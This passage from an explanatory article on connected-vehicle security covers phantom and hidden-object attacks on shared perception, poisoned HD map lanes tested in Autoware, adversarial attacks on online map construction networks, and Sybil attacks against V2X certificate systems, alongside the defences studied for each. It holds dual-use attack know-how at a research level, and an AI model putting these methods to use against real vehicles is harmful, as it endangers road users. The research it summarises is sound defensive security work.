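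In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking space while a real car approached from behind. The attack on shared laser scans hid the approaching car for the first 45 frames. The car reappeared for the last five, but too late, and Apollo registered a collision. This is more serious than the phantom, since pulling out in front of a car is usually more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily.

### Comparing free and occupied space

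Zhang and colleagues' defence relies on the fact that a patch of road can't be empty and occupied at once. Each car uses its own laser scan to divide the surrounding road into free, occupied and unknown areas, and treats everything beyond about 50 metres as unknown. It sends this map, about 10 kilobytes, to the other cars.

The receiving car first adjusts the maps for the movement of objects, since the cars didn't scan at the same instant. It then looks for places that one car marked free and another marked occupied. After setting these aside, it merges the maps and compares them with the output of shared perception. A detected vehicle in free space may be a phantom, and an occupied area with no detected vehicle may mean that an attacker has removed one. If another car's map conflicts with its own, the receiving car uses its own.

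The researchers also tested attacks in which the attacker sent a false free-space map. This didn't help the attacker much, because the honest cars' maps still contradicted the phantom.

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false alarms, but the detection rates in its table range from 81% to 84%. The difference may arise partly because the table's rates are a share of all attempted attacks, including failed ones that left nothing to detect. Either way, about one attack in ten or more got past the defence.

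At Mcity, the defence warned of each collision or hard braking at least 1.5 seconds in advance. In the right-turn scenario, the victim couldn't see the phantom's supposed location, but the third car could, and the defence used its map to detect the phantom. In the merging scenario, the warning came 2.1 seconds before the collision, which is long enough for an automated system to brake but too short for a human driver to take over and work out what is wrong. The whole check took 92 milliseconds, slightly less than the time between laser scans.

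The check has some clear limits:

- At least one honest car must be able to see the spot. In the simulations, honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but each scene had several connected cars close together. Coverage would be much worse on a road where few cars have the equipment.
- It works less well for small objects. False alarms were about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles.
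- It detects a conflict without always showing who caused it. A majority vote can suggest a culprit, but only if most of the cars nearby are honest.
- It takes the HD map as correct and uses it to decide which laser points are on the road. It can't reveal an error in the map itself.

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) report that existing defences, including the free-space comparison, caught fewer than 13% of attacks that moved a real object slightly. A new defence caught 58% to 84%, with 5% false alarms. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) criticises earlier defences for assuming that the receiving car's own data is reliable, and proposes one that doesn't need this assumption.

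### The phantom car at the red light

Detecting a false object protects a car only briefly, because the sender can try again a second later. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh et al., 2025) describes a system that automatically excludes the sender.

In their example, a car is driving straight through a junction while a vehicle on its left blocks the view, so it relies on data from others to know what is coming. An attacker falsely reports that a car is running the red light from that side. The victim slows or stops, which holds up traffic and could cause a rear-end collision. The victim can't check the report, and ignoring it would be reckless if it were true.

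Investigators could find the culprit afterwards by going through message logs, but in the meantime the attacker could deceive many other cars. In CATS, the cars vote instead. Each car compares the data it receives with what its own sensors show. It votes for the sender if they agree and against the sender if they clearly conflict. If it can't see the place in question, it doesn't vote. The votes go over the internet to a central authority, which puts every vehicle into one of three categories:

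- **Trusted** vehicles can vote, and other cars use their data for driving.
- **Untrusted** vehicles can still send data, but other cars only check it and don't act on it. A vehicle can enter this category after very few negative votes and can earn its way out.
- **Banned** vehicles lose their V2X certificates. This requires negative votes in at least two separate periods, 20 seconds each in the tests, so that one misunderstanding doesn't get an honest car banned.

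To stop a few dishonest cars from using false votes to exclude all the others, the authority limits how often each car can cast a negative vote. Cars also compare reports from several trusted senders and reject the minority view, which gives some protection before any vote takes effect.

Asavisanu and colleagues simulated about 12 minutes of rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with over 27,000 vehicles on the road at a time and between 0.2% and 20% of them sending bad data. Some of the vehicles sending bad data had faulty sensors, and others were attackers that alternated between good and bad data. On average, CATS let through 230 times fewer bad messages than the next best system and banned a misbehaving vehicle in less than 58 seconds.

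CATS also blocked 4.2 times as many good messages, but the share blocked was still small, and a car that loses a few good messages still has its own sensors. In one set of Boston runs, CATS blocked about 0.7% of good messages when 5% of vehicles misbehaved and 2.8% when 20% did.

The 230-fold improvement is probably optimistic. The simulator moves cars around a city but doesn't generate their laser scans, so it can't reproduce the mistakes that cars make when they check each other's data. Zhang and colleagues used scans, and their check missed a fair number of attacks. The simulation also assumed that every vehicle had V2X and that no messages were lost. The majority comparison needs at least three cars that can see the same object, so it would help little in the early years of adoption.

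CATS also moves some of the risk to the central authority, which counts the votes, issues the certificates and knows which real vehicle is behind each pseudonym. Asavisanu and colleagues assume the authority is trustworthy and secure, but acknowledge that a breach would threaten both security and privacy. An attacker who controlled the authority could ban honest cars or restore dishonest ones without sending false messages over the radio.

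### A few seconds or several weeks

A phantom car in shared perception lasts only while the attacker keeps sending it and affects only cars within radio range, whereas a false lane in an HD map stays until somebody corrects it, even after the attacker has left, and reaches every car that loads that part of the map. Jeske's false jam is closer to the phantom car, since traffic data goes out of date quickly. Waze users could also add new roads through the app, and that information lasts longer, but neither Jeske nor the Technion team tested whether Waze would accept a false road.

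The weakness at the sender applies fully to HD maps. The conflict with privacy also applies, and is perhaps stronger, because a map company wants to know which reports came from the same car to judge that car's reliability.

The 86% to 99% success rates in the Michigan study don't apply to map updates. They are for attacks by one dishonest car among three to five, on a victim that has a tenth of a second to decide. A map company can wait for days and collect reports from dozens of cars before it changes the map, so one false report on a busy road would be heavily outnumbered.

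More time also helps with the main limit of the free-space comparison, which is that it needs an honest car that can see the spot. Over a week, honest contributors will pass almost any busy junction. If a false map update put a concrete barrier across a lane, every car that drove through it would be evidence against the update.

But comparing free and occupied areas can't verify much of an HD map, because features such as lane arrows, speed limits and the direction of a one-way street don't change which areas are occupied. To check these, the company would have to compare the cars' camera recordings, and many cars upload only processed results.

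Road changes also make false reports harder to identify. If two cars observe the same place at the same moment and disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But if they observe a lane marking on different days, both may be right, because the city may have repainted the lane in between. A map company that treated every contradiction as misbehaviour would penalise the first cars to report a real change, whose reports it needs most.

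Banning the sender also achieves less for a map than for shared perception, where the phantom disappears as soon as other cars stop using the attacker's data. A false map entry remains after the ban, so the company has to find and recheck everything the banned car contributed. This requires a record of which car reported what, which Jeske's tickets were designed to prevent.

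## Driving on an altered HD map: the Autoware simulation

The harm a false lane in a map does depends on how vehicles using that map respond. Sato and colleagues tested this in simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving system. When they widened one lane in an HD map, the simulated car drove partly out of its real lane.

The team altered the map directly, so the experiment covers only the last stage of an attack on a crowdsourced map. It does not show how many fake vehicles, or real vehicles sending false data, it would take to get the wider lane published.

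### One lane, four widths

The simulation was set at a junction in Nishi-Shinjuku, a district of Tokyo with an openly available HD map. Sato and colleagues chose a lane segment 57 metres long and about 3.0 metres wide, and made versions of the map that widened it to 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0 metres. The simulated car was a Lexus 1.895 metres wide. When centred in the real lane, it has about 0.55 metres to spare on each side, so the team treated a deviation of more than 0.5 metres from the normal path as unsafe.

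They compared whole paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. It reflects the largest gap between the paths, so a car that strays for a few metres scores the same as one that strays equally far the whole way.

| Lane width in the map | Deviation of the planned path | Deviation of the driven path |
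|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped early |

The driven figures are averages of three runs. Each extra metre of mapped lane width moved the planned path by about half a metre, as you would expect if one edge of the lane moves outwards and the software plans a path down the middle. The driven path was off by another 6 to 8 centimetres. If the car normally drives in the middle of the lane, a mapped width of 4.5 metres would have put its side roughly half a metre over the real line at the worst point.

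Sato and colleagues put the danger point at a width of 4.0 metres, although their table shows a deviation of more than 0.5 metres at a width of 3.5 metres. The figures differ because the danger point is based on the deviation at five fixed spots (the two ends of the lane, two pedestrian crossings and a point inside the junction). The table gives the Fréchet distance, which covers the whole path and can therefore include a larger deviation elsewhere.

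Some of the measured deviation may have nothing to do with the attack, which could also explain the mismatch. Extending the trend in the table back to the original width of 3.0 metres leaves about 0.27 metres of deviation with no widening. Comparing two runs on the unaltered map would show how much deviation occurs without the attack, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

At 5.0 metres, the car stopped before its destination because the planned path was unrealistic. Autoware had not identified the map as false. Stopping is better than driving into oncoming traffic, but a car stopped at a junction is also a hazard.

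In another test, the team extended the lane into the opposing lane and added a false centreline, which the car followed closely. They show this result only as a picture, without distances.

Widening a lane by a third or more seems like a large change in a map meant to be accurate to centimetres, although the researchers describe their changes as small. A company that compared the new width with the old one should notice the difference.

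### Would a real car do the same?

The test used one junction, one lane and one driving system, all in simulation. Sato and colleagues expect similar results from other software that plans with HD maps, such as Baidu's Apollo, but didn't test any. They expect the results to apply less to cars like Tesla's, which rely mainly on live perception.

A real car's cameras might also see the painted line and correct the path. The researchers accept this, but point out that cameras help least where snow, dust or wear hides the markings, or where the paint has gaps, as it often does at junctions. Probably the most important question the experiment leaves open is how much weight a car should give to its cameras and to its map when they disagree.

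Sato and colleagues recommend checking the map for inconsistencies before release and digitally signing updates. But if the company had already accepted the wider lane from crowdsourced reports, it would sign the false map.

### Which entries mislead which decisions, and for how long

The same team classified map alterations by the part of the driving system they would mislead. The table below combines this classification with the team's update intervals for each map layer.

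| Altered entry | Function affected | Possible result | Update interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape or existence of a lane, or its centreline | Mission planning (the route), localisation | Wrong lane, unsafe manoeuvres | Days to weeks |
| Speed limit or curvature | Behaviour planning | Unsafe acceleration or braking | Days to weeks |
| Lane direction or identifier | Mission planning | Wrong route | Days to weeks |
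| Position of a sign | Localisation | Misleading navigation | Days to weeks |
| Existence or content of a sign | Perception | Wrong traffic rule applied | Days to weeks |
| Traffic information | Behaviour and motion planning | Route into congestion or a hazard | Real time |
| Point cloud | Localisation, behaviour planning | Less accurate position | Weeks to months |

The classification is mostly informed judgement, since the team tested only lane shape, and even that result doesn't quite fit it. The wider lane changed the car's exact path through the junction, which is part of motion planning, but the classification doesn't list motion planning for lanes. It also leaves mission planning out of the row on traffic information, although a false traffic jam mainly affects the choice of route, which is part of mission planning.

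An update removes a false entry only if it brings new, independent evidence about that spot, so the update intervals are only a rough guide to how long the entry might survive. Suppose a company publishes its lane map every week and carries over every lane that nobody has disputed. A false lane then stays until enough cars report a difference. If the company requires dozens of matching reports for any change, the rule that made the false lane hard to add also delays its removal. Dozens of cars may cross a busy junction in minutes, but on a quiet road the false lane could outlast several updates. If the false data came from a compromised supplier, the next delivery could bring it back.

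Ordinary changes along a road also make false map entries harder to spot, because a car has to tolerate some mismatch with its map on a normal day. Dannaoui, Laconte and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where Localization Fails*, scanned an 850-metre route around a French university campus every week from February to April 2025. They counted a laser point as new if it lay more than 30 centimetres from anything in the first week's map. At a typical spot, the number of new points was about 2% to 3% of the number in the map, and the share reached 9.5% in a week when a large truck was parked beside the route. The typical share hardly grew over the nine weeks, so much of the mismatch was probably temporary.

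### How a map error shifts the car's position

Autoware normally locates the vehicle by matching laser scans against a separate point cloud. Sato and colleagues changed only the lane map and didn't measure localisation, so their results concern planning.

Other systems locate the car using the lane map itself. Poggenhans, Salscheider and Stiller matched road markings and borders seen by a stereo camera to those on the map, and combined the result with wheel measurements and a cheap satellite receiver. In such a system, a misplaced marking on the map can shift the car's estimated position.

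How far an altered map shifts the car's estimated position depends on how much weight the system gives the map. Many systems combine their position estimates with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to sources with smaller assumed errors. *Geo-referencing Autonomous Vehicles Using LoD2 and HD Maps* (Wahbah, Ramme and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that predicts the car's position from its motion, compares the prediction with a match to the map, and corrects the prediction by an amount that depends on the assumed errors of both.

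As a simplified example of the effect, suppose a car has two estimates of its sideways position, a satellite fix with an uncertainty of 1 metre and a map match with an uncertainty of 0.1 metres. These are realistic orders of magnitude. *Minimum required accuracy for HD maps* (Křehlík, Vanžura and Skokan, 2023) gives an accuracy of a few metres for satellite positioning alone and about 10 centimetres when it is combined with other sensors.

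Each estimate gets a weight of one divided by its uncertainty squared. That is 1 for the satellite fix and 100 for the map match, so the match counts for 100/101 of the result. If the map has the marking 0.5 metres out of place, the estimate moves by

0.5 m × 100/101 ≈ 0.495 m.

The car ends up with almost the whole map error. The filter still outputs an uncertainty of about 0.1 metres (the square root of 1/101), because its calculation assumes that the map is right. The real error is about five times the 10 centimetres that an automated vehicle can tolerate, and the filter's uncertainty does not reflect it.

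The vehicle can't detect the map error from the satellite fix either. With an uncertainty of 1 metre, the fix would differ from even a correct map match by half a metre or more most of the time. Wahbah and colleagues say that corrected satellite positioning can reach 3 centimetres. With that accuracy, the same map error would move the position estimate by only about 4 centimetres. But they add that buildings in cities block and reflect the signals.

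A car can misjudge its position and still drive in the right place on the road. If the map shifts both edges of a lane by 0.5 metres, and the car uses those edges both to locate itself and to steer, the two errors nearly cancel and the car stays close to the middle of the real lane. The danger comes when parts of the map are inconsistent with each other. In the Autoware test, the lane was false but the point cloud used for localisation was not, so there was no localisation error to offset the error in the lane.

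The type of landmark altered also matters. *Exploiting Sparse Semantic HD Maps for Self-Driving Vehicle Localization* (2019) describes a system that gets its sideways position mainly from mapped lanes and uses signs to improve its position along the road. Its median error was 6 centimetres sideways and 1.12 metres along the road. A misplaced lane should therefore cause mostly sideways errors, and a misplaced sign mostly errors along the road. Sideways errors are generally worse, because even a small one can put the car in the wrong lane on the map.

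The closest measurement of this effect comes from a different kind of map. *Radio-to-Pose Information for Gauge-Drift Correction in Cooperative Localization* (2026) describes a system that locates a group of devices using a map of how strongly the surroundings weaken radio signals. The results followed the same pattern as the calculation above: when the researchers shifted the map by 1 metre, the group's estimated position was wrong by 0.98 metres, while the reported uncertainty stayed below 0.2 metres.

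A version that allowed for errors in the map cut the position error from 0.66 to 0.17 metres when the signal values were wrong, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 metres when the map was shifted, because it allowed for wrong values and not for a shift. The system therefore has to allow for the particular way in which the map is wrong, rather than just trust the map less overall.

### How other landmarks expose the error

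Suppose the car in the example can also see a sign that the map shows in the right place, and that this match has the same 0.1-metre uncertainty. The two matches differ by 0.5 metres. Ordinary measurement errors would typically make them differ by about 0.14 metres, so this gap is about 3.5 times as large and would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 comparisons.

If one of two landmarks is wrong, the car can't tell which, but with five it can identify the one that disagrees with the other four. Even a filter that averaged all five without checking them would shift its position estimate by only about 10 centimetres.

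Researchers have used this kind of comparison on real roads to find mapping mistakes, though not attacks. *HD Map Errors Detection using Smoothing and Multiple Drives* describes a method that detected wrongly mapped signs on public roads by comparing where a car observes signs with where the map places them. Repeated drives made small errors easier to find. In *Estimating the reliability of georeferenced lane markings for map-aided localization*, a similar method detected wrongly mapped markings after one pass and reduced their effect on later passes. So the first car to encounter a false entry is the least protected, unless other cars have already checked the road.

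Comparing landmarks doesn't work if a whole section of the map has moved, because their positions relative to each other stay the same. The company needs an outside reference, such as satellite positions from many drives. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 fixes, each with an uncertainty of 1 metre, reduces the uncertainty to 0.1 metres, which makes a half-metre shift obvious. *Error Decomposition for Hybrid Localization Systems* (2024) proposes a related method for separating map offsets from errors in a vehicle's own sensors. The method assumes that satellite errors average to zero, which seems doubtful between tall buildings, where reflections may push every fix in the same direction.

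Once a car detects a mismatch, it still has to locate itself. In road tests for *An Experimental Evaluation of Robustness and Precision for Long-term LiDAR-based Localization* (2020), the system ignored the map when the match was too poor, and its estimated position then sometimes diverged from the true one. When the car updated the map as it drove, the researchers saw no large errors. Results were stable when the system also kept the mapped positions of fixed structures unchanged, which prevented repeated updates from gradually moving the whole map.

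*ROLL* (2022) describes a compromise in which the car builds a temporary map wherever the stored one stops matching. Its overall error was 23.9 centimetres, which would keep a car roughly on course but is more than twice the 10-centimetre limit.

### When the live map is wrong too

A car can also check its stored map against what its sensors detect. Many newer cars do online map construction, in which a neural network draws the nearby lane dividers, road edges and crossings from camera images as the car drives.

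This check is less independent when the network also takes the stored map as an input. *NavMapFusion* (2025) presents a network that uses an ordinary navigation map to help draw a detailed live map. With the right navigation map, it scored 26.6% on mean average precision, a standard measure of how well the drawn lines match the real ones. With a map of a different real location, it scored 17.8%, which is worse than the 22.4% scored by MapDiffusion, a network that uses no stored map.

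Supplying wrong maps in 10% of training examples made the network much less vulnerable to them. It then scored 24.0% with the wrong map and 24.7% with the right one, though this training lowered its best score by about two points. The wrong maps showed entirely different places, and a map with one false lane would probably be harder to recognise.

*D2HDMap* (2026) warns that even small errors in a car's position or heading can misalign the stored map with the car's view and make the live map much worse, and that many earlier systems were not trained to handle such errors. The effect of a heading error grows with distance, and an error of one degree misplaces a lane marking 30 metres away by about half a metre. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) examines the reverse problem, in which poorly localised fleet cars produce distorted map data.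 A false map entry that shifts a car's estimated position might therefore also distort the car's next report, but none of these studies tests that.

### Honest cars that draw the wrong road

Many crowdsourced reports also begin with online map construction, so a network that maps an altered road incorrectly could make an honest owner's car send a false report.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that online map construction networks tend to draw symmetrical roads. At forks and merges, where one edge of the road turns away and the other runs straight, they often draw both edges straight. The paper tested 100 such scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of real driving data. With no interference, the widely used network MapTR made this mistake in about a third of the scenes, and an older network,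 VectorMapNet, made it in 60 of the 100.

The team then altered the scenes to provoke the mistake. The share in which the planner could not reach at least one of its goals rose from 27% to 44%. In a second attack, which made a turn appear too early, the share with a planned path crossing the real road edge rose from 10% to 27%. (The abstract gives 27% as the size of the second increase, but the increase was 17 percentage points.)

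The researchers also tried the attacks on a test vehicle at eight places on closed roads. MapTR missed the turn at seven or eight of them, depending on the method, compared with one under normal conditions. It drew the turn too early at two or three, compared with none under normal conditions. The researchers ran MapTR on images collected by the vehicle, so no car steered by the false maps.

Much of the same team published a stronger attack in August 2026. In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier attempts often failed because another road edge remained visible and the network used it to work out the road's true shape. Unaltered landmarks protect localisation in a similar way. The team designed the new attack to overcome this protection. Across three networks, it raised the share of scenes with unreachable goals from 26–27% to 51–55%, and the share with unsafe paths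 from 10–14% to 30–33%. They reproduced both kinds of error with a vehicle on a closed field.

In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for realistic changes in a road's appearance that would mislead MapTR. They generated the altered images with full access to the network, which favours the attacker. MapTR detected an average of 3.4 road boundaries per scene, down from 8.1, and the planned path crossed one of the original boundaries in up to 52% of scenes. In a separate attack, MapTR drew an average of 1.9 nonexistent boundaries per scene, and the planned path stopped well short or swerved in a third of scenes.

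The abstract also reports that the first attack corrupted 96% of planned paths. That figure counts every path whose cost score in the planner rose at all, so the 52% is more informative. A small test on a closed road produced a missing lane divider and a nonexistent pedestrian crossing.

The network, MapTR, made many of these mistakes without an attacker. It missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered samples, although most of the misses were minor. Among the samples that the researchers picked as the worst, the planned path left the road in up to 28%. A map company therefore has to deal with such errors even when no one is attacking it, and better networks would help with both these errors and attacks.

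The defences tested so far help only partly:

- **Retraining on asymmetric roads.** Lou and colleagues trained MapTR further on 2,471 images of forks, merges and similar roads. Under attack, this cut the share of scenes with unreachable goals by up to 11 percentage points but the share with unsafe paths by only 3.
- **Adding laser scans.** The attacks had less effect on a network that combined cameras with laser scans. Goals were unreachable in up to 27% of scenes and paths were unsafe in up to 18%, compared with as many as 39% and 31% for the newer camera-only networks they tested.
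- **Filtering the images.** Wang, Song and colleagues tried three filters, which restored 54% to 81% of the boundaries hidden by conventional image noise but only 19% to 36% of those hidden by their realistic changes. One filter did remove about 78% of the invented boundaries.

None of the three studies uploaded a false map to a shared server. Map fusion would catch a mistake that one car makes on one drive, but an altered scene could mislead many passing cars in the same way, without the attacker needing fake identities. Still, the cars probably wouldn't all make the same mistake. Lou and colleagues found that the effect faded as the car moved past and that some attacks failed at night. In their tests, an attack designed for MapTR still increased unreachable goals by up to 15 percentage points on VectorMapNet, but did not significantly increase unsafe paths. Such differences would help a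 map built from several carmakers' vehicles more than one built from a single fleet running the same software.

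## The V2X certificate system and the limits of signed messages

A map company that wants several cars to confirm a change has to know that the reports came from different cars. V2X engineers have worked on the related problem of how a vehicle can trust a radio message from a stranger. They give every vehicle digital certificates from a recognised authority, which it uses to sign its messages. This keeps out anyone without a certificate, but it doesn't show how many cars are sending, because each car has many certificates at once to protect its driver's privacy.

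### From the factory to a signed message

The US design is the Security Credential Management System (SCMS). Henry (2019), in *Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications*, a paper from the security company ESCRYPT, describes how a car gets its credentials:

1. During manufacture, in a secure environment, the car receives an enrolment certificate. This is its long-term credential, and it uses it only to ask for others.
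2. The car asks a registration authority for pseudonym certificates, through a proxy that hides its location. The authority expands this one request into thousands and shuffles them with other cars' requests.
3. A separate certificate authority signs the pseudonym certificates and encrypts them so that only the car can read them. It sees the certificates but doesn't know whose they are, while the registration authority knows who is asking but can't see the certificates.
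4. Two linkage authorities each contribute a hidden number to every certificate. Neither can tell alone which certificates belong to the same car, but together they can.

On the road, the car broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking, and signs each message with the private key for its current certificate. The receiving car checks that the certificate leads back to a root authority it trusts, hasn't expired, permits this kind of message and isn't on a list of revoked certificates. It then checks the signature with the certificate's public key, and this check fails if anyone changed the message after it was signed.

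The European design divides the work between fewer bodies. An enrolment authority knows the car's identity, and a separate authorisation authority issues the pseudonym certificates, which Europeans call authorisation tickets. Certificate authorities may take part only if they are on a central trust list, according to *EU CCMS Security Policy*, a summary by the international standards committee ISO/TC 204.

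| | US design | European design |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates valid at once | 20 | Up to 100 |
| Supply loaded in advance | Up to 3 years | At most 3 months |
| Linkage authorities | Two | None |
| Removing a car | Refuse it new certificates and publish a revocation list | Refuse it new certificates (first release of the policy) |

The US figures come from Henry. The European limit of three months and the rule on removal appear in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehaviour Detection; Release 2* (2020), from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The ceiling of 100 comes from the European Commission's certificate policy, which also limits each ticket's life to a week.

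A full US supply is 3,120 certificates, or 20 a week for three years. The designers made it this large so that cars could keep working for three years without contacting the system.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the sender had the private key of an authorised certificate and that nobody has altered the message since, but not that the content is true. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an association of car and telecoms companies, points out that the sender may even have stolen the certificate and its key.

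Secure hardware protects a car's keys well against theft, because nobody can extract them from the chip that holds them. But the chip signs whatever the car's software gives it, including false data like that of the dishonest car in the Michigan study. ETSI's 2020 study likewise concluded that certificates can't prevent attacks on the meaning of a message, and that the safety system needs a way to detect misbehaving senders.

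A signature does make a false report harder to disown, provided that the authorities can trace the certificate to a car.

### Why one car has 20 valid certificates

If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with enough radio receivers could follow it around a city. The car therefore has to switch certificates regularly, and the obvious way to prevent a Sybil attack would be to make only one of its certificates valid at a time.

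A car that may be offline for years would need a large supply of certificates if it used each one only once. Switching every five minutes would take 2,016 certificates a week, or about 314,000 for three years. If the car instead has 20 certificates that are all valid for the whole week, it can switch just as often with 3,120 over the three years. But it has to reuse them, so an observer who records the same certificate on Monday and Thursday knows that it was the same car.

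The larger problem is that a dishonest car can use all 20 certificates at the same time. Henry points out that no single part of the US system can tell that car from 20 separate vehicles. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) notes more generally that the design of the credential system largely determines how easy a Sybil attack is, and therefore which detection methods are suitable.

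A map company that requires reports from dozens of vehicles cannot count vehicles by counting certificates, because 40 valid US certificates could belong to two cars. It could give each car a single account and count those, but that would create the same conflict with privacy that Jeske found with phones.

Having several certificate providers also makes it harder to stop a car from holding certificates with overlapping validity periods. *Security and Privacy in Vehicular Social Networks* (2020) explains that a single provider could record what it had issued to each car and make sure that the periods never overlapped. With several providers, a car could request a set from each. The providers can't compare records, because the system keeps them separate to prevent them from combining their information about a driver.

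In the paper's solution, the car first gets an anonymous ticket from an identity provider, then exchanges it for pseudonym certificates. (A European authorisation ticket, by contrast, is itself a certificate.) Each ticket works only once and at only one certificate provider, but the identity provider can't see which one. The identity provider therefore limits how many sets of certificates a car can collect, without learning roughly where the car is.

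### Excluding Sybil attackers with certainty

*Deterministic Sybil attack exclusion in cooperative-intelligent transportation systems* (Trauernicht and Bißmeyer, 2019) proposed a way to exclude Sybil attackers from the European system. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof of Distinct Identity* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the design follows the standards, prevents cars from reusing authorisation tickets and excludes attackers for the long term. It also avoids excluding honest vehicles by mistake and protects their privacy during an investigation. According to 5GAA, the authorities could revoke all of an attacker's certificates without linkage authorities.

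"Deterministic" presumably means that the evidence proves whether a car has broken the rules, whereas a statistical detector estimates how suspicious it looks. That is a major advantage when the penalty is permanent exclusion. But a rule about identities gives no grounds for excluding a car that uses one identity at a time and lies about the road, because that isn't a Sybil attack.

The ban on reuse probably reduces privacy or flexibility. If it limits each ticket to one stretch of driving, a car can no longer make a small supply last by reusing tickets. With 100 tickets a week, a private car driven for an hour a day could still switch about every four minutes. A taxi driven 80 hours a week could switch only every 48 minutes, which makes it much easier to follow. The system could issue more tickets, but it would have to produce them and cars would have to store them.

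Privacy also depends on who can link a car's tickets. An authority can exclude a car only if someone can link its tickets, so the scheme has to allow linking but restrict it to genuine investigations.

Tao and colleagues suggest instead that cars prove to each other that they are distinct. The issuing authority gives each car a secret set of numbers and attaches to each of the car's pseudonyms an equation that those numbers solve. A car shows that another pseudonym isn't its own by proving that its secret numbers don't solve that pseudonym's equation.

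A toy version with two secret numbers shows the idea:

- Car A's secret is (2, 3). Its two pseudonyms carry the equations x² + 2y² = 22 and 3x² + y² = 21, and the secret solves both.
- Car B's secret is (1, 4). Its pseudonym carries 2x² + y² = 18.
- Car A's secret gives 17 in car B's equation, so car A can prove that it isn't car B. It can't prove that its own two pseudonyms belong to different cars, because the same secret solves both.

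Anyone could solve these small equations by trial and error. The paper's example has four unknowns raised to the eighth power, which the researchers consider hard enough to keep the secret safe. The car uses a zero-knowledge proof, so other cars learn that the secrets differ without learning either one.

Tao and colleagues deliberately limited their protection against Sybil attacks to vehicles near one another. They reasoned that a driver doesn't care whether a nearby vehicle also appears to be in another city, so each car needs to prove only that it is distinct from the cars around it. This makes sense for a collision warning but less sense for a map, where reports may arrive over a week from cars that never met. Checking every pair among 36 reports would take 630 comparisons, and each car would need to know the other pseudonyms when it made its proofs. A mapping company would need a version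 that works for reports made at different times. Tao and colleagues also left a realistic city-scale simulation for future work.

### From a suspicious message to a revoked car

Misbehaviour detection begins in the car that receives a message. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), published in January 2026, sorts the checks a receiving car can make into five classes. The car can look for:

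- values that are implausible in themselves
- conflicts with the sender's earlier messages of the same type
- conflicts with what the car knows about its surroundings, including map data
- conflicts with its own sensors
- conflicts with other types of message from the sender, or with messages from other vehicles.

The third class depends on the receiving car's map being right. A car with a false lane in its map might flag an honest neighbour's position as suspicious.

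If the car reports a message, it includes the original message and its certificate, and lists the checks the message failed. The car signs the report with its own pseudonym certificate and encrypts it for a central misbehaviour authority. Including the original helps prevent false accusations, because an accuser can't forge another car's signature. The accuser can still lie about the circumstances, for example by claiming that its sensors showed an empty road.

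Reporting causes the first delay, because ETSI's 2026 standard doesn't treat it as a real-time process. A car may store its report until it has a connection, which could be a mobile link, home Wi-Fi, a charging station or the diagnostic port at a garage. The car decides whether to react before a verdict, for example by ignoring the sender, and the standard doesn't cover that decision.

The misbehaviour authority then has to work out what happened. Henry wrote in 2019 that nobody had defined how it should do this. 5GAA describes one approach, looking for several apparent ghost vehicles reported at about the same place and time. In the US system, the authority can then ask the linkage authorities whether the certificates belong to one car. Both linkage authorities must cooperate, so the misbehaviour authority can't identify a driver by itself.

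If it decides to remove the car, it can tell the registration authority to refuse the car new certificates, which is quick but leaves the car with those it has already downloaded. It can also publish a revocation list so that other vehicles reject those certificates.

A US revocation list contains a seed for each revoked car instead of thousands of certificates. The seed is a number from which every receiver can calculate the car's 20 linkage values for the current week. A one-way calculation turns each week's seed into the next week's, so the entry covers all future certificates. Nobody can reverse it, so the driver's earlier journeys stay private. With 10,000 revoked cars, each receiver would calculate 200,000 values for one week.

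Getting the list to every car is harder. The designers assumed that cars could be offline for up to three years, but, as Henry notes, an offline car can't download the latest list. Cars could pass updates to each other, but in 2019 nobody knew how quickly these would spread. If a car is never revoked, it can keep misbehaving for up to three years.

In Europe, the authorisation authority would look up the suspicious ticket in its records and send the enrolment authority an encrypted signature that identifies the car's enrolment. The first release of the policy required only what ETSI calls passive revocation, in which the car gets no new tickets and the old ones expire. A car that had just loaded a full supply could therefore keep sending validly signed messages for almost three months after the revocation decision. By comparison, the CATS voting system took less than a minute on average in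 simulation.

A map company can apply a revocation sooner than a car on the road can, because its server is always online. But it also has to recheck what a banned car reported before the ban, and the published seed can't be used to find those earlier reports because the calculation is one-way. The company would need its own record linking them, or help from the authorities.

### False accusations

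A reporting system also gives attackers a way to remove honest cars. Henry explains that a dishonest car could use its 20 certificates to pose as 20 witnesses against an innocent one. The authority therefore has to investigate the accusers as well as the accused. This means drivers give up some privacy by reporting, and those who value it may prefer not to report.

Carmakers have a similar incentive. 5GAA asks how to prevent a carmaker from keeping its customers' reports private while benefiting from everyone else's. It also raises the possibility of a carmaker reporting other makers' vehicles more readily than its own.

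Henry suggests relying more on reports from roadside units. A traffic light has no journeys to keep private, normally has only one valid certificate, and is probably supervised more closely than a car. But many roads have no such equipment, including the quiet ones where few honest cars could contradict a false map report.

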